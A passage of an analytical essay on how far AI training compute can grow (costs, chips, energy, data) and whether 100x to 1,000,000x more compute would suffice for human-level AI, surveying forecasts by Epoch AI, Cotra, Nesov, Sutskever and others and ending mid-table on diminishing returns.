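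AI chips need stacks of fast memory beside the processor, and in 2024 memory makers had sold nearly all they could produce until 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that memory had grown to nearly two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Either a shortage or a decision to put more memory on each chip would raise memory's share. In both cases, cheaper processors now reduce the cost of a chip by less than they used to.

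Companies can still fund the growth in compute, but with less cash to spare. By Epoch AI's figures, investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of US GDP, or a little over $400 billion a year. In June 2026, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months, so further growth would depend more on borrowing or outside investors. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic nevertheless concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that spending on compute is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

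The forecast of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 still looks reasonable. Epoch AI also judged continued growth feasible in *AI in 2030* (September 2025). The most credible reasons it gave for a slowdown included a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy.

### Bigger budgets, better chips and longer runs

Growth in training compute has several sources, and they won't all last equally long. Vladimir Nesov's figures for the large training systems of 2024 and 2026 imply that their cost rose 2.35x a year and that compute per dollar improved about 1.4x a year. Together, these increased the systems' compute 3.3x a year, which matches Epoch AI's rate for the largest sites. Training runs have also become 1.4x longer each year, which brings the growth in training compute to 4.6x a year. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for a little over half of this growth, and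 better chips and longer runs for about a fifth each.

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of compute growth to run out. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that frontier runs will reach a year around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Beyond a year, a developer would usually do better to wait for newer chips and methods. Lengthening a run from 100 days to a year multiplies its compute by 3.65, but that gain can't be repeated. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks total growth could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

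Developers can also devote a larger share of the world's chips to one model. Training Grok 4 used about 0.14% of the chip-hours that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could provide in a year. A run 100 times larger would use 14%, and one 1,000 times larger would take all of those chips for well over a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they still have room to expand. But once their share stops rising and training runs stop getting longer, training compute can't grow faster than the total stock of chips. Training also competes for chips with serving customers, and Epoch AI's newsletter reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

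Bigger budgets are the largest source of growth and the hardest to forecast. If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5x a year until the end of 2030, it would reach about 2 billion H100-equivalents. Even with compute per dollar improving 1.4x a year, those chips and their data centres would cost very roughly $18 trillion and draw several hundred gigawatts. Spending on that scale makes sense only if AI can do a substantial part of the work that people are now paid to do. Epoch AI puts global pay at about $60 trillion a year, and argues that investing trillions to capture even a fraction of it would be worthwhile if AI could replace labour. Without such returns, budget growth will have to slow, probably before 2030.

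### Longer waits for bigger projects

Even investors who could afford 1,000x more compute might not buy it all at once. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that they would prefer to scale up in steps of about 10x and see what each step earned before paying for the next. If the first step disappoints, they will have lost far less than if they had gone straight to 1,000x.

Larger projects take longer to produce those results. A developer can rent up to $30 million of chips almost immediately, but buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A $3 billion project usually needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build, and a project of $10 billion to $30 billion needs a very large data centre or power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, existing chip factories may no longer be enough, and a new one takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute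 adds roughly a year between the decision to build and the first revenue.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that stock had been growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer waits, Epoch AI puts the date at about 2035. The delay applies mainly to a developer's total compute. Epoch AI thought training runs could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of that total.

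This argument is stronger against a 1,000x run than against a 100x run. By the earlier estimate, a site for a 1,000x run in 2030 would cost about $320 billion. If the run required a new chip factory, work on the factory would have had to start in 2025 or 2026.

The waits may be shorter. xAI completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, a company can apply for permits before it has the money, and a government that wanted to move quickly could pay for several stages at once. Better evidence of what more capable models will earn would also let investors commit to the next step before the last one has paid off. Epoch AI acknowledges that the delay per tenfold increase could be as short as four months. Spending so far hasn't shown the predicted slowdown. OpenAI's compute spending is growing 3x a year, faster than the 2.2x growth in the 2025 projection. This is weak evidence, though, because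 much of today's spending follows from commitments companies made years ago.

### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* comes to a similar conclusion by looking at spending. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips, and in 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 newer ones. For 2026, Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 even newer chips, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. Total computing speed would then have grown about 160x in four years, or 3.55x a year. His forecast works out at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, close to the roughly one million that Epoch AI expects Abilene to reach in November 2026.

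If costs keep rising 2.35x a year, a leading training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible and the 2030 figure out of the question unless AI has become far more capable by then. The 2028 system could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP, 100x Grok 4. If budgets stop growing at that point, compute will grow only as fast as compute per dollar, at about 1.4x a year. Each further tenfold increase would then take almost seven years, so training compute would reach 1,000x Grok 4 around 2035 and 1,000,000x in the mid-2050s.

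Several replies to the essay argue that this is too pessimistic. If demand stopped growing so fast, Nvidia would have to accept lower profit margins, which could make data centres 30% to 60% cheaper. Nesov replies that a 60% saving would bring the later dates forward by only 2.8 years, since it can happen only once. Another commenter expected AI chip production to keep growing about 1.3x a year and the chips to improve 1.2x a year, for total growth of 1.56x a year. At that rate, 1,000x would arrive around 2033 and 1,000,000x around 2049.

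The main uncertainty is whether budgets will level off in 2028, since Nesov predicts a slowdown only if AI falls short of transformative commercial success. Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic has grown several-fold since he wrote, which makes a $140 billion system easier to finance but isn't evidence that anyone could finance one costing several trillion.

### Running out of text

Training data is a separate limit, and newer model designs make it tighter. Sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token, reach a given loss with less compute but need more text. Nesov cites measurements in which a model that activates 1/8 of its network needs 3x as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model, and one that activates 1/32 needs 6x as many. He also notes that Meta found 40 tokens per parameter best for Llama 3, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Multiplying 40 by 6 gives 240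 tokens per active parameter for a model that activates 1/32 of its network.

| Tokens needed | Grok 4's compute | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, 20 per parameter | 41 trillion | 410 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 41,000 trillion |
| Very sparse model, 240 per active parameter | 140 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 4,500 trillion | 140,000 trillion |

The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by early 2025 contained about 40 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion, though much of it is poor. Developers can also reuse text. Up to about 5 repetitions are nearly as good as new text, and up to 15 are still somewhat useful. For a very sparse model at 100x, Nesov imagines using 100 trillion tokens 14 times each, but doubts that it would work well. One reply to his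 essay adds that very large collections already contain thousands of documents explaining the same ideas, so further repetition might help less than it did in small experiments.

Images and video could add training data. Epoch AI's estimate of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens includes them and accounts for repeating data and filtering it for quality. At least the upper end of that range is enough for the 100x and 1,000x runs for both kinds of model, but not for a 1,000,000x run. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning from video.

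Models can also write new training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI estimates that generating enough good data for a training run would take about as much compute as the run itself. A developer that relied entirely on generated data and had 100 times the compute could therefore do a run only 50 times larger, a loss of 0.3 orders of magnitude. That estimate is speculative, and models trained too heavily on their own output can get worse. But if it is roughly right, developers who run short of text could keep scaling by using up to about twice as much compute per run.

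### How much better chips can get

If budgets level off, growth will depend on hardware. In 2023, the magazine Asterisk described two physical limits on shrinking transistors, the tiny switches in a chip. The first is heat. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, and when that energy gets close to the energy of random molecular motion, the transistor starts switching on and off by itself. One estimate puts this limit for silicon at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, which the industry will probably reach by 2030. The second comes from the light that factories use to print circuits, which can't produce details much finer than its wavelength. The chair of the industry's planning body expected manufacturers to reach that limit around 2029.

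Chips can still improve after transistors stop shrinking. Asterisk estimated that stacking transistors in layers could fit at least 10x as many on a chip by 2030, and perhaps another 10x in the following decade. Chips designed only for AI might be up to 10x faster. Switches that use light, or other replacements for transistors, could in theory bring a further 5x to 1,000x, but they may never become practical. Stacked layers are harder to cool, so energy per operation may not fall by as much.

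Asterisk also warned that memory could limit scaling. Over 20 years, chips' arithmetic had become 90,000x faster, but the speed at which they could fetch data had grown only 30x. In Asterisk's most pessimistic scenario, training compute could grow no more than 3x by 2030. Grok 4 used 25x as much as GPT-4 two years later, so developers have found ways around that limit.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that hardware, software and algorithms together can sustain growth even on a constant budget of power. If efficiency doubles β times a year and C₀ is one year's compute at the initial efficiency, total compute after t years is

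C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2))

If efficiency doubles every two years, similar to Moore's law, reaching 100x takes about 10 years, 1,000x takes 17 and 1,000,000x takes 37. If it doubles every year, they take 6, 9 and 19 years. These times are based on all the compute used over the whole period, so a single run of a year or less would reach each multiple later. Lu includes better algorithms in efficiency, so his faster rates partly count the same gains as effective compute does. He argues that continued scaling needs these doublings, not that they will happen.

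Recent hardware trends give the optimists some support. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6x. In one quarter of 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled, although the number of chips rose only about 65%.

Improvements like these make the next 1,000x easier, but a millionfold increase would still be far off. Suppose a developer had 16 GW for a year, roughly the power needed for the 1,000x run. To train with 1,000,000x Grok 4's compute, it would need chips about 2,800 times as energy-efficient as those of 2025. If efficiency kept improving at its historical rate of 1.28x a year, that would take 32 years. Even if stacking and specialised designs made chips 100x as efficient, a year-long run would still need about 440 GW, nearly the average output of every power station in the United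 States combined. An economy that AI had already transformed might supply that much, since AI systems and robots could speed up the construction of power plants and chip factories, and a millionfold increase before the 2040s probably depends on a transformation of this kind.

### How attainable each multiple is

The second column shows what happens if training compute keeps growing 4x to 5x a year. The third shows what happens if budgets stop growing in 2028, as Nesov assumes. The last column compares both scenarios with the sites, chips and money available in 2026.

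| Multiple of Grok 4 | If the trend continues | If budgets level off in 2028 | How attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100x (5e28 FLOP) | 2028 | 2028 | Likely between 2028 and 2030. One site already under construction could do it in about 300 days. |
| 1,000x (5e29 FLOP) | late 2029 to mid-2030 | about 2035 | Plausible between 2030 and 2035. It needs about $320 billion and 16 GW for one run in 2030, or less if it comes later. |
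| 1,000,000x (5e32 FLOP) | 2034 to 2035 | mid-2050s | Very unlikely before the 2040s unless AI itself transforms the economy. It needs far more efficient chips, new sources of data and new ways of connecting chips. |

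## Would another 100x, or another million, be enough for human-level ability?

Forecasters can extrapolate loss, test scores and task length, but no known value of these measures corresponds to human-level ability. To predict when AI will reach it, they must assume how much compute it takes. They also use different standards for human-level ability, and a model could meet one but not another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* forecasts transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

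### An induction from two steps

The simplest argument for optimism extrapolates from past models. GPT-2 could write a sensible paragraph but soon became incoherent. GPT-3 used 75x as much compute and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples. GPT-4 used 67x as much as GPT-3 and did well on professional exams. So the next 100x should bring another improvement that everyone notices, and 1,000,000x should bring roughly three.

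The argument assumes that the improvements were real, that compute caused them, that the next increase in compute will bring as much improvement as the last, and that the abilities models still lack will improve with compute in the same way as the ones they have gained.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is only partly true, because algorithms improved as well. Each of the two steps increased effective compute by about 300x to 1,000x. With today's algorithms, another 100x in compute would be roughly two thirds to four fifths of a step, 1,000x would be one step or slightly more, and 1,000,000x would be two or a little over. The third premise has some support from the roughly log-linear trends in capability, though sudden jumps on particular tests make it hard to predict which abilities will come next.

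The fourth premise is the weak one. Chess programs improved steadily with compute for six decades without getting any better at conversation, because the extra compute only improved their chess. Language models are a better case for induction, since more pre-training improves nearly everything they do. But people remember the abilities that appeared at each step more than the ones that didn't, such as learning a job over several months. Two steps are also a small sample. Even if all four premises hold, they only justify expecting a noticeably better model, which may still fall short of a person.

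### Probability spread over orders of magnitude

Someone who doesn't know how much compute human-level ability requires can reasonably spread their probability over orders of magnitude of compute. If they spread it evenly over the number of FLOP instead, 90% of the probability would fall in the last tenfold increase of the range, because most of the FLOP are there.

Suppose the compute needed for human-level ability is equally likely to lie anywhere in the 12 orders of magnitude above Grok 4, from 5e26 to 5e38 FLOP. The top of this range is a little below 1e40 FLOP, which *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives as a reasonable hard upper bound. Another 100x would cover two of the 12 orders of magnitude, so it would have a 17% chance of being enough. The chance would be 25% for 1,000x and 50% for 1,000,000x.

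The chance in any one year depends on how fast compute grows. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves 1.5x a year, investment grows 2.5x and algorithms improve 3x. Multiplied together, these give 11.25x a year, which they round down to 10x. The table uses their figures and counts better algorithms as extra compute.

| What keeps growing | Effective compute | Chance in the first year | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
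|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 10x a year | 8.3% | 6 |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5x a year | 5.4% | 9 |
| Hardware only | 1.5x a year | 1.5% | 34 |

A forecaster who expects spending to level off should expect the yearly chance of reaching human-level ability to drop, even if each tenfold increase in compute is as likely to get there as the last.

Under the prior used so far, some amount of compute is certain to be enough. Many sceptics think no amount would be, at least with anything like current methods. The next table assigns part of the probability to "never by scaling" and spreads the rest evenly over the 12 orders of magnitude.

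| Probability of "never" today | 100x is enough | 1,000x | 1,000,000x | "Never" if 1,000,000x fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 13% | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% | 13% | 25% | 67% |
| 90% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 95% |

Two people can agree about every trend in chips, spending and algorithms and still differ tenfold on how likely another 1,000x of compute is to be enough for human-level ability. Something like this seems to have happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a large forecasting exercise. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put the participants' expectations about investment and algorithms into Epoch AI's model. The model implied transformative AI by 2070, but the participants gave that less than a 20% chance. If the model's result means at least even odds, they must have put 60% or more on its basic premise being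 wrong.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to replace this kind of guess with an estimate based on the human brain. In her main method, she starts with how much computation a brain does per second and assumes a model of similar size. She then uses scaling laws to estimate how many training examples the model would need. The compute required also depends on the length of each example, which is how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If that takes a day instead of a second, the total rises 86,400-fold, or nearly five orders of magnitude.

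Cotra combined several such anchors in a weighted average. The most extreme counted all the computation in animal brains over all of evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the human brain, with examples lasting hours to days, barely changes the result. The requirement was about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute.

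Her central date for AGI was in the 2050s, which now looks late to most forecasters. Astral Codex Ten traces the error to how fast effective compute would grow. Cotra expected about 3.6x a year, and the actual rate was about 10.7x. At constant rates, 12 orders of magnitude take 22 years in the first case and 12 in the second. (Cotra's date was later than 22 years would suggest because she also expected growth in spending to slow.)

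Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but expected algorithms to improve only about 1.3x a year instead of 3x. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7x a year. She lowered the rate because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no system can do yet. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system had become easy. She had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least.

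Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model kept a compute requirement but let AI speed up AI research. This moved the central date from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates, it gave 2030.

That result corrects how quickly compute grows, but the estimate of how much is required remains untested. It has still persuaded some people that the method was sound and only the inputs were wrong. The 2030 date matches what many forecasters now believe, but no event has confirmed it. Grok 4 used about 1,700x GPT-3's compute, and five years of algorithms improving 3x a year add another 240x. Together, these gains cover 5.6 of the 12 orders of magnitude in Cotra's range. By this estimate, another 100x or 1,000x would still fall well short of the requirement, while 1,000,000x would almost reach it.

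Cotra revised her view in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median date of 2040. She had decided that automating AI research would be enough to make AI transformative, and that AI might not need long training examples to do so. Her probabilities rise by almost 4 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040, then by only 1 point a year until 2050, because she thought the spending boom couldn't last past 2040 without producing transformative AI. She also gave scaled-up versions of 2020's methods about an 80% chance of working, which corresponds to the 20% row in the table above.

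### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He didn't trust the anchors, because the amount of computation a brain does is weak evidence of how much a very different machine needs. He also expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant before the forecast date in the 2050s, because so many people would be looking for one. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and a trend in engine power would not have measured what they learned.

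Astral Codex Ten replies that no such break has occurred. The scaling laws have mostly held, and although the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 made task length grow faster, the change was too small to count as a break. But the blog gives Yudkowsky credit for saying that AI would arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because someone found something better. The first now looks likely.

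The reply is fair about the years since 2020, but it doesn't support the anchors. We would see the same steady progress if the requirement were 1e30 FLOP, or 1e40, or if current methods would level off just short of it. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued more narrowly that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered some of the most important growth rates as single numbers instead of ranges. That criticism has held up better. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones that forecasters now consider most likely.

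### From predicting text to passing for an expert

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu objected that Cotra's anchors left a range of over 20 orders of magnitude and gave no intermediate predictions to test. Their "direct approach" derives the compute requirement from loss. It assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones, the model must be at least as competent as the scientists who write the real ones.

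An ideal judge, like the one in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of two models, needs about 1.76 divided by the reducible loss, in tokens, to tell a model from a person with 90% confidence. A human judge misses most of the clues and needs more text by some factor s, so the number of tokens is

k = 1.76 × s / (L − E)

Barnett and Besiroglu choose the k that a transformative model would have to reach, solve for the loss, and use the Chinchilla law to find the compute. An average scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. Epoch AI's interactive version uses a range for k centred on about 21,000. Its middle guess for s is 53, and the 15th and 85th percentiles are roughly 10 and 290. The table gives the effective compute required as a multiple of Grok 4's, using the published Chinchilla law.

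| Tokens the judge must need | s = 290 | s = 53 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | already reached | 21,000x | 1 billion x |
| 21,000 | 1,800x | 100 million x | 5 trillion x |

The estimated compute requirement varies by nine orders of magnitude depending on how well people can spot machine-written text, which nobody had measured properly. The range is so wide because reducible loss falls so slowly with compute. Uncertainty about the irreducible loss is also a problem, because the middle case requires a reducible loss of about 0.004 nats, which is far smaller than that uncertainty.

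Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound because a model might do excellent research without sounding like a human researcher, just as a strong Go program is easy to tell from a person. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each estimate's distance from 1e25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. This lowers the middle case from about 5e34 to 1e32 FLOP. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett also gives 1e32 as the centre of his own distribution, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude.

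Barnett's figure assumes 2023 algorithms, so we should multiply Grok 4's compute by about 9 to account for two years of algorithmic progress. Given that Grok 4 wasn't enough, his distribution gives 100x more compute a 15% chance of being enough, 1,000x a 27% chance and 1,000,000x a 69% chance. Spreading probability evenly over 12 orders of magnitude gives almost the same answers for the first two multiples.

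With its default settings in 2023, Epoch AI's interactive model put the median date for transformative AI at 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and 57% by 2030. Transformative AI didn't arrive by 2025, which was the likely outcome under the model. Epoch AI warned that these estimates weren't its overall views. Barnett, in an essay also published by Epoch AI, argues for a more cautious 47% chance before 2043, although he too treats compute as the main driver of progress.

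### Counting up from current models

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast on progress between past models rather than on brains or human judges. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between them. He expected about five more by the end of 2027, which he thought would bring a jump of the same size, to something like an expert researcher. He also expected extra gains from tools and better ways of using the models.

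Effective compute was keeping to his schedule as of mid-2025. Grok 4 used 25x GPT-4's compute, and algorithms improving 3x a year add about 13x, for a total gain of 2.5 orders of magnitude roughly halfway through his schedule. It is harder to check whether the full jump will produce the abilities he expects. His requirement comes from the school analogy, so it restates the fourth premise of the induction. A high-school student becomes a researcher through years of learning from teachers and mistakes, but a model with more effective compute may improve in quite different ways.

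Newer forecasts estimate how much compute is needed from the length of tasks AI can complete. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder". This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is a lower bar than AGI, but reaching it could speed up later AI progress.

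According to Astral Codex Ten, the group guessed that AI would start to seriously improve itself once it could do tasks that take people a few weeks to a few months. Suppose models now succeed at one-day tasks half the time. The table shows how much more training compute they would need to do longer tasks, given the two measured elasticities of task length and no change in algorithms.

| Task length needed | Elasticity of 0.454 | Elasticity of 0.62 |
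|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 390x | 80x |
| Three months | 9,200x | 800x |

Another 100x is enough in only one of the four cases, and 1,000x is enough in three. Better algorithms would reduce the compute needed in all four. But a 50% success rate on well-specified software tasks may not be enough to replace anyone, and Astral Codex Ten cautions that METR's time horizons don't translate perfectly to real work.

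### Sutskever's doubts about another 100x

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up SSI, made the best-known case against the induction in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He said that 100x more scale would certainly make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. He expects current methods to keep improving for a while and then "peter out" before they produce a system that learns as well as a person.

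His reason is that models generalise much worse than people do. He describes two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Models resemble the first student, because developers collect every available problem and then generate more. He also suspects that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with the public tests in mind, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

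Sutskever accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, which may explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But our ancestors didn't do mathematics or write software, and people still learn these from far fewer examples than models need. He concludes that human brains use a better learning method, which researchers could find. He does allow that neurons may do more computation than we think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

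The Chinchilla law supports him on one point, because making a model larger reduces the text it needs to reach a given loss only up to a limit. When model size and data are well balanced, the shortage of data accounts for 55% of the reducible loss, and even an infinitely large model would still need about an eighth as much text to reach the same loss. People learn language from perhaps a hundred-thousandth as much text as the largest models use, so larger models trained in the same way can't close that gap. However, a model doesn't have to learn efficiently from scratch. If pre-training has already taught it most of what a job requires, it may need only a few examples to learn the rest, and nobody has shown that learning from a few examples stops improving with scale.

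Sutskever's target is also more demanding than many others. He wants an AI that can join a company and learn any job, and he thinks companies could earn enormous revenue from models that never reach that level. Another 100x in compute might automate most programming without proving him wrong. His forecast isn't especially late, since he expects human-like learners in 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045, and Cotra's revised central date of 2040 falls within that range. They disagree mainly about how AI will get there.

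Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and argues that language models won't reach human-level intelligence at any scale. He thinks text describes the world in too little detail for a system to learn how the world works and plan its actions. He favours systems that learn to predict the physical world from video and other sensory data. In terms of the earlier table, LeCun puts nearly all his probability on "never by scaling" for language models, and Sutskever puts a good deal of his there.

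### The case that scaling will keep working

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has long expected scaling to lead to human-level AI. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes his 2023 guess that within two or three years, a model might seem like a generally well-educated person even after an hour's conversation. He later predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The first prediction has held up fairly well, but an hour's conversation hardly tests whether a model can learn over months. The second is much more demanding, and its 2030 deadline is still several years away.

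Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, increasing those resources 1,000,000x adds three times as much intelligence as increasing them 100x. He also argued that each equal gain in intelligence is worth far more than the one before. Sutskever could accept the logarithmic relationship and still reject the conclusion that more scaling would be enough for human-level ability, because the relationship doesn't establish how much intelligence separates today's models from people, or whether this measure of intelligence includes learning on the job.

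All three chief executives have a stake in the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI raise money to buy more compute, while SSI has much less compute and is betting on new ideas.

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, take a position between the two camps. They think effective compute could grow another 1,000x by the end of the decade. Yet they report a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe (pre-training, then fine-tuning, then freezing the model's parameters) isn't enough for AGI. It still lacks reliable long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, and robust decision-making. They expect researchers to add these by developing the recipe further, and don't think AGI necessarily requires a completely new one. They agree with Sutskever that something is missing, but disagree with him about how hard it will be to find.

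They also offer a theoretical reason for optimism. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes, sets an upper limit on machine intelligence. Training a very large model to predict very varied data can be seen as roughly approximating part of AIXI, and they know of no fundamental obstacle to improving the approximation. But they call the argument incomplete, and brute-force approximations of AIXI need rapidly growing compute for steady gains.

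More compute could matter a great deal even if no single model gets much smarter. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls 4x a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. If developers reach human-level AI, they could run millions of copies, which together might achieve far more than any one person.

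### What the models of 2026 can show

In 2026, AI systems have done things that few people expected so soon. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. These results are evidence against the view that current methods would have stalled by now. But Sutskever gave no date for a stall, and these are mostly tasks with answers that software can check, where he would expect intensive practice to work best.

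They don't test his claim about another 100x, because almost certainly no one has trained a model that large. Even the largest site of 2026 would need nearly two years to train one.

Outsiders also can't tell how much of the recent progress came from compute. GPT-6 Astra scores about 20 ECI points higher than Grok 4. If OpenAI used ten times as much training compute as Grok 4 took, the Llama slope of 9 points per tenfold increase would account for nearly half of the gain, which would support the induction. If it used the same amount, all of the gain would have come from better methods and data, which would suggest that researchers are finding new ideas faster than Sutskever feared.

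Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) noted that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pre-training compared with reinforcement learning. But larger models cost more to serve to hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI might have decided against using one even if it would have been much more capable.

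## How to tell diminishing returns from other reasons for fast or slow progress

Commentators have announced the end of scaling several times, usually after one disappointing model. A single release can't show that returns to compute are falling, because its developer has usually changed the methods, the data and the amount of reasoning as well. These steps help to isolate the effect of compute:

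1. Choose the measure, and decide how small a gain would count as a disappointment, before seeing the results.
2. Compare models from one family that differ only in compute.
3. Divide each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in compute. This gives the gain per tenfold increase.
4. Check whether that gain falls as compute grows, and whether it falls by more than the error bars allow.
5. If it does, rule out the other causes in the table.

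| Other cause | How it misleads | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated test | Gains shrink as scores approach 100% | The odds of a correct answer, or a harder test |
| Unbalanced training | Too much or too little text for the model's size wastes compute | How much compute a well-balanced model would need for the same loss |
| Slower growth in compute | The gain per year falls, but the gain per tenfold doesn't | Scores plotted against compute instead of dates |
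| New algorithms or data | Compute gets credit for gains it didn't cause | Old and new methods at the same compute |
| More inference | Scores rise although training hasn't changed | Scores at an equal number of tokens per answer |

### The steps applied to Llama 3.1

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The 70-billion model took 8.75x as much compute as the smallest, and the largest took 5.8x as much as the 70-billion model. Epoch AI gives them ECI scores of 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. Scores rose by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute in the first step and 4.6 in the second, which looks like sharply diminishing returns.

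Part of the drop comes from unbalanced training. The smallest model was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times Chinchilla's ratio. By the published Chinchilla law, a well-balanced model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute. If we correct all three models for this, as Whitfill and colleagues did, the first step in compute becomes about 17x and the second about 5x. The gains are then roughly 8 and 5 points per tenfold increase in compute.

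The remaining drop is within the error bars. The 90% intervals for the three scores are 104 to 121, 120 to 127 and 125 to 131. A straight line from the smallest model to the largest would put the middle one at 124, well inside its interval. Returns may be falling within this family, but three models are too few to establish that.

### The "wall" reports of late 2024

In late 2024, several news outlets reported that new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the people building them. *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* collects some of the reporting. Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to employees who had used or tested it. Orion might not beat older models at coding. The proposed explanations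 were a shortage of good text and the use of synthetic data that made the new model resemble the old ones.

The essay concluded from this that returns to pre-training were levelling off, while longer reasoning might still improve models. Headlines made the broader claim that scaling was dead.

Comparing Orion's improvement over GPT-4 with GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 is misleading without accounting for the compute behind each step. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with about 10x GPT-4's pre-training compute, whereas GPT-4 used 67x as much as GPT-3. If returns are log-linear, a 10x step should bring a little over half the gain of a 67x step. The table uses scores from an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index, with InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, in place of GPT-3.

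| Step | Increase in compute | ECI gain | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 67x | 21.2 | 11.6 |
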